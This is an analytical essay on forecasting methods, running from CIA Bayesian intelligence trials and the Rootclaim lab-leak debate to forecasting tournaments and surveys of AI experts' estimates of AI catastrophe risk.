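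By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American photographs confirmed the missiles later that month.

Nine months of evidence had changed the odds by a factor of only 10, so someone who started at 100 to 1 against missiles would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October. The change was small partly because the exercise merged reports of the same event to avoid double counting, which left few separate items. Zlotnick expected the starting odds to outweigh the evidence in many other cases too. He suggested telling policymakers how much the evidence had changed the odds, and repeating the calculation with several sets of ratios to see whether the conclusion changed.

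Even odds in early October would have been a useful warning, but the people choosing the ratios in 1967 knew that the missiles had been there. Zlotnick later wrote that the ratios in such a replay should reflect how analysts read the evidence at the time, which is hard to guarantee. A test on current events avoids hindsight, but little changes in most weeks, and nobody can pick in advance the rare week that a warning system is meant to catch.

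### Six analysts in September 1969

The agency's best-documented test on current events had this weakness. In August 1969, during a border dispute, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices then estimated the chance of an attack in September. Their estimates on 30 August were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

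Each week in September the analysts gave a new direct estimate. They also supplied the inputs for a second one, as follows.

1. Each analyst listed the events of the past week that had affected their opinion. An event could be something that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists.
2. The organisers merged the lists and tried to remove overlaps. If one analyst had listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and another a war-related contact between the two countries' officials, the merged list contained a single event.
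3. Each analyst judged how likely it was that each event had really occurred, how likely it would be if an attack were coming, and how likely it would be if not.
4. A version of Bayes's rule turned these answers into a new probability for each analyst, which became that analyst's prior for the following week.

No attack came, so lower probabilities were more accurate. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability was below the direct estimate throughout the month. The exception was Analyst B, who had started highest, at 85%. His calculated probability was always above his direct estimate, and therefore less accurate.

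This is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowers estimates looks good when nothing happens. Analysts could also have improved on their direct estimates by halving them without looking at any evidence. A month of peace, like a century free of AI catastrophe, barely distinguishes between two low forecasts. If a typical analyst estimated 20% directly and 10% by calculation, the peaceful month favored the calculated estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The five lower results don't count as five separate successes, since they all concerned the same month and relied on the same list of events.

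Supporters of the method predicted that the calculated figures would have been higher than the direct ones if an attack had been coming, but the trial could not test this.

Fisk's article also inconsistently describes the event the analysts were predicting, as a strike on China's nuclear facilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack and a war. Some of the spread between 20% and 85% may have come from analysts picturing different events.

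### Reports on the Middle East

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports for policymakers. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes three series of these reports, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive in 1974, on war between the Soviet Union and China, and on Arab-Israeli hostilities from autumn 1974 to June 1976. For the Middle East, analysts divided their probability among four hypotheses about the next 30 days: an Arab attack led by Syria, an Israeli attack, an Egyptian withdrawal from the disengagement agreement, and none of these. Most analysts started with a 70 to 95% probability of no hostilities.

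In Schweitzer's worked example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of "war and scarcity". The analyst judges that the minister would be 99% likely to say this if an attack were coming and 80% likely if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.24, which raises the chance of an attack to 12%.

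Even ratios this small compound if analysts treat every gloomy speech as new evidence, so Schweitzer's analysts had instructions to rate only one item from any group they thought overlapped.

Some analysts also disliked where their line on the chart of calculated probabilities was heading, and sometimes chose their numbers to move it. The early reports showed which analyst was behind each line. The organisers responded by making those lines anonymous and adding a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their own names. Schweitzer says this almost entirely solved the problem. The people in Edwards's experiment who could see their running totals may have been doing something similar, though they had no reputations at stake.

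An appendix to Schweitzer's article lists other difficulties:

- News reports cover events and rarely mention that nothing has changed, although that may be good evidence of peace. When this seemed important, the organisers added an item asking how likely it was that only the listed events would occur under each hypothesis.
- A probability of zero for any item permanently rules out a hypothesis, whatever evidence arrives later, so analysts had to use a very small number instead.
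- A few analysts had such a distorted sense of probability that they needed constant retraining.
- Evidence about the next 30 days goes out of date. The organisers dropped old items and recalculated from the analysts' original intuitive probabilities, which they also refreshed from time to time.

Refreshing the starting probabilities brought holistic judgment back into the calculation. It also risked double counting, because an analyst's new intuition could already reflect recent items that the calculation then used again.

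Schweitzer reports that the calculated probabilities moved away from even odds sooner than the analysts' own opinions did, and that most analysts came to agree with them. But the hostilities in question never broke out during any of the three series, and he acknowledged that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until hostilities did break out during a series.

### A record of disagreement

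Fisk and Schweitzer were both more confident that the method showed why analysts disagreed. Before the 1969 trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. During the trial, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking. Analyst B's numbers showed that he thought the visit was irrelevant, while Analyst E treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk could not tell which analyst was right, but their superiors at least knew what to ask them about. He called the method "a kind of accounting system". Schweitzer also found that an apparent clash of opinions was often only a disagreement about what a few items meant.

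This seems to be the best-supported result of the CIA trials, although much of the benefit may not depend on Bayes's rule. The analysts in 1969 praised the weekly exchange for showing them evidence and arguments from other offices. A shared list of events, with each analyst's view of how much each event mattered, might have given them the same benefit without any multiplication. Schweitzer thought readers may have liked his reports mainly for their brevity and charts.

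Readers' approval is a poor guide to accuracy. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in some of its reports in 1976 and then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied favoured the change, partly because it increased their confidence in the agency's judgments, but the agency did not ask them whether the percentages were right.

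### Modern experiments with analysts

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain later promoted the analysis of competing hypotheses, which resembles the stated-ratio method but is cruder. An analyst draws a table of hypotheses and evidence and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it therefore ranks below one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

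Researchers tested this technique on 50 British analysts. Half had just learned it and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. All of them read about a man from a region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population. They also read how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which ones the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the probabilities that he belonged to the four tribes were 8, 15, 46 and 31%.

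The table shows how far various sets of answers were from these figures on average. The last two rows are simple calculations for comparison.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Analysts using the technique | 26 |
| Analysts working freely | 21 |
| All analysts, corrected to add up to 100% | 15 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
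| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |

The technique did not help, and the gap between the two groups was small enough to be chance. The analysts' main mistake was giving probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The totals averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Support theory predicts totals above 100% for a question with four separate answers. When analysts instead judged whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%.

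Correcting the totals reduced the average error by about a third, and averaging the corrected answers reduced it further. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) gives some independent support for this approach. In its experiment on poker hands, people with more coherent probabilities were also more accurate. But much of the improvement in the analysts' answers came from removing obvious errors. A typical analyst's corrected answers were no better than giving every tribe 25%, and the average across all 50 analysts was about as good as repeating the population shares printed in the question.

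One result does support Zlotnick's argument for letting people judge the evidence and a formula combine it. Analysts who used the technique were much better at rating how informative each characteristic was (their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the other group), but their final probabilities were no better. Considering each item under every hypothesis apparently helped them judge the evidence, but they had no sound rule for combining it. Multiplying the likelihoods would have given exactly the right answer, but only because the question supplied them.

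Training may help analysts combine probabilities. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* describes teaching analysts to sort cases into branching groups and count them. This improved their answers to problems that included all the necessary numbers.

Analysts may be less biased without such techniques than advocates of the techniques often assume. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that earlier experiments found little sign of confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in British analysts, and that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting. However, they tend to be underconfident. In a set of more than 2,000 real forecasts, researchers could remove much of the error by moving the analysts' probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

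That correction addresses the conservatism that worried Edwards without requiring anyone to state a likelihood ratio, but it needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should test their techniques in experiments instead of assuming that any structure is better than none.

### Rootclaim's method

Rootclaim, a project that the entrepreneur Saar Wilf has been developing since 2016, is the most ambitious recent attempt to use stated ratios on real questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *I. Saar's COV-2*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the method with the question of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. About 14% of Russian men in their sixties do. Rootclaim lowers this by 30% for Putin's healthy lifestyle and by 5% for his lack of family history, which gives about 9.5%.

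It then multiplies the odds by likelihood ratios. Putin has not disappeared from public view for long periods, which is four times as likely if he is healthy. He has kept his hair, which counts against cancer by a factor of 2, but his face has become swollen, which counts for it by a factor of 6. These three items leave the probability at about 7%, and others raise it to 14%.

Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation* states that "if the inputs are right, the outputs are indisputable". Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including its view that the virus behind COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no public profile, accepted and argued that the virus had passed to people from wild animals sold at the city's Huanan seafood market.

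The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. Three long sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. In early 2024 both judges decided in Miller's favor.

### One ratio that decided the calculation

The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the Huanan market, and about half of the first 40 or so patients had links to it. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan. Since only about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, he put the chance that it would surface there at 1 in 10,000.

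Wilf replied that the market was crowded, cold and badly ventilated, and that later outbreaks in China had often begun at seafood markets with no wild animals. Miller thought contaminated frozen food had caused those outbreaks, and pointed out that the virus had spread through the Huanan market no faster than elsewhere.

To get a likelihood ratio, each person also needed the chance of a first cluster at the market if the virus had a natural origin. All the figures in the table are conditional on the pandemic having begun in Wuhan.

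| | Chance if natural | Chance if leaked | Ratio in favour of a natural origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rootclaim | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Van Treuren | 40% | 0.04% | 1,000 |
| Stansifer | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Miller | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 |

Their estimates for the natural case differed by less than a factor of 3. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the chance of a market cluster after a leak, and Rootclaim's own estimate of that chance had risen from 0.4–4% in the first session to 10% in the third.

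Van Treuren's calculation ended at about 280 to 1 for a natural origin and Stansifer's at about 1,300 to 1. If we replace only their market figures with Rootclaim's, Stansifer's odds become even and van Treuren's become 2.4 to 1 in favour of a leak. So the judges' numerical conclusions depended on the market evidence, which would be hard to discover from a purely verbal argument.

### How extreme a ratio should be

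Wilf objected to Miller's 1 in 10,000, comparing it to a prosecutor's claim that a DNA match has only a one in a billion chance of occurring if the defendant is innocent. Laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence far more often than that, so the true ratio is much weaker. In his view, Miller should likewise have used the probability that his own argument about the market was wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction for extreme estimates, and Wilf applied it to a single piece of evidence.

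Alexander agreed with the principle but showed that people can take it too far. Someone could list 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, give each one a 1% chance. If the reasons are independent, the sun has only a 37% chance of rising.

The correction is also misleading if only one side makes it. Wilf's best evidence was the furin cleavage site, a short insertion in the virus's genes that helps it infect human airways and that none of its known close relatives has. He said he could have put the chance of its evolving naturally at one in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. If one in a million was defensible, combining it with Miller's 1 in 10,000 for the market would have favoured a leak by 100 to 1. Combining Wilf's 1 in 20 with Miller's uncorrected figure instead favours a natural origin by 500 to 1. If both people had used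 1 in 20, the two items would have cancelled out.

Anyone who combines likelihood ratios from several people has to know which people have already allowed for error in theirs. The same applies to a list of arguments about AI risk, where one contributor may give a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 1,000 for evidence they find equally convincing.

Wilf also thought it suspicious to find very strong evidence on both sides. If one fact favours a leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1, an extraordinary coincidence has happened whichever hypothesis is true. A mistake in the analysis is more likely than such a coincidence. Alexander lowered some of his own ratios for this reason, though he noted that anyone who examines fifty features of a virus should expect to find a one-in-fifty coincidence.

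### Twenty-three orders of magnitude

Alexander compared six calculations of the odds, by Wilf, Miller, the two judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. The highest and lowest odds differed by a factor of 10²³.

Most of this gap came from Miller, who had multiplied the probabilities of about twenty unlikely events that a leak would supposedly require. He gave a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose an odd version of the furin cleavage site and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add another odd feature to it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but both choices could come from a general interest in testing unusual designs, which would make the combination more likely than that. Miller later acknowledged that he might also have counted the need for secrecy several times in different forms.

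Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* explains that Miller's most extreme odds were "100% trolling", a parody of his opponent's method, so it would be unfair to treat them as his considered opinion.

Without Miller, the estimates still covered about seven orders of magnitude. The four people who had not taken sides in the debate differed by a factor of about 50. Even a factor of 16 is enough to turn an 80% probability of a leak into a 20% one. These four agreed on a natural origin only because all of them were far from even odds.

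Alexander partly defends the method on Astral Codex Ten. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of a natural origin, their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000, and people often disagree this much without writing down any ratios. Stating the ratios may just make such disagreements visible. But Rootclaim aimed to settle them, and Alexander concluded that there was too much evidence and no reliable way to put numbers on it. He suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they independently reached the same answers. Researchers could run that test on AI risk too, since it doesn't require knowing the truth, although five people with the same training might make the same mistakes.

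### The verdict and Rootclaim's reply

In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argued that he lost the debate because of his caution. He said Rootclaim had given the natural explanation the benefit of the doubt and avoided extreme ratios, while Miller had shown no such caution. Wilf thought that when the judges couldn't tell who was right on a point, they settled on a figure between the two sides' numbers, which favoured the side with the more extreme ones.

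He also argued that people had mistaken the probability of a market cluster after a leak for a likelihood ratio. The ratio also depends on the probability of such a cluster if the virus was natural, which he now put below 3%. He thought it overconfident to put the probability after a leak below 1%, so the ratio could be no more than about 3. Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, complained that Alexander had not taken the time to understand this analysis fully. Rootclaim ended the debate more confident of a leak than it had been at the start.

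The judges said they did not base their decisions mainly on the calculations. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, which he said he included only because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively as well as numerically and was relieved when the results agreed. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to decide which evidence to include and what numbers to give it. The verdict therefore reflects the strength of the two sides' cases about the virus more than the merits of their methods of estimation. Miller's command of the details, which Wilf himself praised, may have mattered more than either side's arithmetic.

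Superforecasters who studied the question at around the same time gave a natural origin a 75% chance, and a survey of 168 scientists also favoured it. But the dispute continues, and the economist Andrew Levin has since published another Bayesian analysis, which splits the overall likelihood ratio into four parts. The blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) opens with a colleague asking whether Levin's paper should leave a sensible person "very convinced it was a lab leak". A summary from the Hoover Institution, where Levin presented the work, still describes the virus's origin as "murky". Nobody can score these estimates for accuracy until someone finds decisive evidence, such as an infected animal from the market's suppliers or a laboratory record of the virus.

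## What forecasting tournaments show about method and accuracy

Nobody can yet score the estimates of where COVID-19 came from. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by using hundreds of questions that resolve soon. The best-studied forecasters are from the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence community's tournament of 2011 to 2015. They gave probabilities for events in world politics and could revise them as often as they liked until a question closed, typically after about three months.

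### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned forecasters to conditions within the tournament to test three possible sources of accuracy: training, teamwork, and "tracking", which meant grouping the best forecasters together (Mellers and colleagues, 2014). About half the forecasters had to take a roughly hour-long training course. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the course improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% in each of the four seasons.

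An untrained forecaster with average habits would score about 0.36 on Brier's original scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. A 9% improvement would lower that to about 0.33, which is a good result for an hour's work, but most of the error would remain.

Part of the course taught people to start from a base rate. To estimate the chance that a president will lose office in the next three months, for example, a forecaster would first look at other leaders in a similar position. If 4 in 100 of them lost office within three months, 4% is a sensible prior to update as news arrives. The course also covered combining conflicting sources and updating on new information. Everyone in the trained group was taught all of this, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates alone.

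### Frequent small revisions

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 forecasters on 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points between them. Superforecasters working in teams made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

Forecasters who updated more often and in smaller steps tended to be more accurate. All else equal, a forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question had an expected Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.39 for one who made 1.1 (lower is better). Changing a forecast by 10 percentage points at a time instead of 31 was associated with the same improvement. The researchers measured habits on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so a lucky run on a few questions can't explain the link.

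Frequent revisions and small revisions seem to be linked to accuracy for different reasons. Forecasters who revised frequently started out no more accurate than others but improved as the question went on, presumably because they kept up with the news. Those who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts. If an event is not going to happen, a forecaster who starts at 5% has only five points to move, compared with fifty for one who starts at 50%. Small revisions are therefore largely a sign of a good starting point, and a forecaster who starts badly and deliberately makes small revisions will take longer to correct the error.

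A small step in percentage points can still be a strong reaction to evidence if it starts from a low probability.

The project's researchers wrote in Scientific American that trained forecasters made smaller and more frequent revisions than the control group. The training was not designed to change these habits, but the smaller revisions statistically accounted for part of its effect on accuracy.

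### Whether good forecasters use Bayes's rule

In Edwards's experiments, people revised their estimates much too little. To see whether tournament forecasters did the same, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts after shrinking or enlarging each revision by up to 30%. If a person had gone from 25% to 45% and then to 9%, revisions 30% larger would have taken them from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. They scored the last forecast in each altered series.

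Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, so the forecasters had been revising their forecasts by nearly the right amount. They had advantages that Edwards's students lacked, including regular feedback on their scores and the freedom to pick their questions. Some errors may also cancel out in the average, such as over-reacting to weak evidence and under-reacting to strong evidence.

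The forecasters behaved roughly as Bayes's rule requires, at least on average, but they may not have calculated with it. The tournament collected probabilities, so there is no record of anyone's likelihood ratios. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, wrote with Dan Gardner in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that many superforecasters know Bayes's theorem but rarely work through the numbers. They usually start from a base rate and revise their estimates often, which is closer to holistic judgment.

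That is good evidence that holistic judgment can be accurate on questions about the next few months. It doesn't show that stating ratios would be worse, because the project never randomly assigned some forecasters to state ratios and others to judge holistically. A written list might have made the superforecasters even more accurate, or the extra work might have led them to revise less often.

Accuracy may depend more on who is forecasting than on which method they use. Atanasov (2023) reviews research suggesting that the skill of a crowd's members may affect its accuracy more than how their forecasts are collected or combined.

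AI systems now make the missing experiment much easier to run. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be chance. Researchers could have one such system answer thousands of questions by each method, far more than the 37 events in AuditForecast's comparison. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions, such as conditional forecasts. The same uncertainty applies to estimates of AI catastrophe, which are even less ordinary.

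### Averaging forecasts

Averaging improves forecasts whatever method people used to make them. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 40%.

| | 10% | 40% | Mean of the two scores | Score of a 25% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 1.62 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.125 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.125 |

The averaged forecast beats the pair's average score by 0.045 either way. Under the Brier score, averaging always helps in this way when forecasters disagree, because squaring penalises one large error more than two medium ones. The same applies to AI catastrophe, where the average of a sceptic's and a pessimist's forecasts will score better than the two do on average, but worse than whichever forecast was closer.

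Averaging forecasts helps more when the better forecasters are selected or given more weight. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with good records, and its combined forecasts then beat those of prediction markets. Wilson's contest showed the same effect among bots, where the ten best finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

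Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

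From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the year 2100.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally saw another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers wanted to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

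The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so they also paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would say. They called success at this "intersubjective accuracy". Participants who scored well on it tended to give lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. This may be a sign of good judgment, or it may only mean that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others will say.

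The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. The extinction estimates are odds of about 1 to 262 and 1 to 32, so a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the superforecasters' median to about the experts'.

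The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously.

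### Four months without agreement

Very few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

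Even perfect Bayesians could have failed to agree, because people who start from different odds and give each new fact the same likelihood ratio stay just as far apart in relative terms. Discussion narrows the gap only if each side knew things the other didn't, or if someone decides they had misjudged a piece of evidence. The tournament participants gave probabilities and explained them in prose, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from their starting odds. The CIA's trials in the 1960s and 1970s did record starting odds and the ratios given to evidence.

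Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another thought comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind on such complex subjects. Better conversations might have helped a little, but in a smaller 2023 project, people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and, Karger told 80,000 Hours, came to understand one another's arguments well, yet their views did not move much closer.

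### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how each group did on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI: three about scores on standard tests (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension) and one about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

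| AI progress that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each row favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better only if the results were independent. They are strongly correlated, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four. The true combined ratio may therefore not be much higher than the ratio for a single row.

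The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected more from new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

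Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules.

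Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat extrapolation.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The institute scored participants on 38 short-run questions, hoping to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. Those with the best scores had about the same views on long-term risk as those with the worst, and all of the correlations were close to zero.

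This result undercuts the argument that superforecasters' records make their 0.38% the more reliable figure. Those records come mostly from questions about politics a few months ahead, and superforecasters had no advantage here even on questions two or three years ahead. Nor does their error about the mathematical olympiad show that they are wrong about extinction. The most accurate participants didn't give systematically higher risks, and a person can expect rapid progress while also expecting it to go safely.

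A lack of correlation doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to AI risk, though. Thirty-eight questions, several overlapping, give only a rough measure of skill, and few had much to do with why AI might be dangerous. Karger also told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the long-run figures may be poor measures of what people think.

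The success of simple rules doesn't show how to estimate the risk of catastrophe either. A rule that predicts no change gives human extinction a probability of 0% every year, and that forecast will look perfectly accurate in every year that people survive to check it.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer may again show who expected faster progress, but it will provide little direct evidence about danger.

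### The expert panel on AI

Since 2025 the institute has also run monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, which tracks what these groups expect from AI and why. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, a broader group than the 2022 tournament drew on.

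In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even the 10% is below the 12% that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave without assuming rapid progress. The estimates apparently depend at least as much on which experts are asked as on what happened in the four years between.

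These conditional forecasts also suggest how much a mistake about AI progress should change an estimate of risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 60% would raise the estimate to 6.8%, which is less than double. Underestimating AI progress therefore probably explains only part of the eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, unless superforecasters think speed matters much more than the panel does.

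The calculation requires a probability of rapid progress, but the panel's best-known figure, 23%, is a forecast of the share of the panel that would later describe progress as rapid. A forecaster could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would say so, or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would. Aigazine, an online magazine, reported the figure as experts' odds of rapid progress by 2030. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to the way it presented the result, and the institute revised its report.

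AI has progressed faster on software tasks in 2026 than experts and superforecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and respondents expected about three and a half hours by December. One model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

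Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same order of accuracy as in the tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

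Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. The panel rated the likely effect by 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Four months of argument in 2022 had barely moved either side on long-run risk. Seeing AI improve may therefore persuade people more than hearing that it will, though the two questions were different.

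AI's abilities may also be easier to forecast than the politics around them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the well-known predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical ones held up but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that methods such as extending a trend line are bad at predicting politics. If so, even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of catastrophe, which depends partly on how governments respond.

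The panel's median forecast is a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

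## Surveys and direct estimates of AI risk

Most published figures for AI risk are holistic judgments from surveys. Unlike tournament participants, survey respondents usually don't discuss their reasons with anyone or receive a score for accuracy. Researchers can't compare the answers with outcomes yet, but they can check whether similar people give similar answers when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

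### The AI Impacts survey

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey. For the 2023 edition, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Most respondents answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

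| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the median can't be explained by worried researchers being more willing to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

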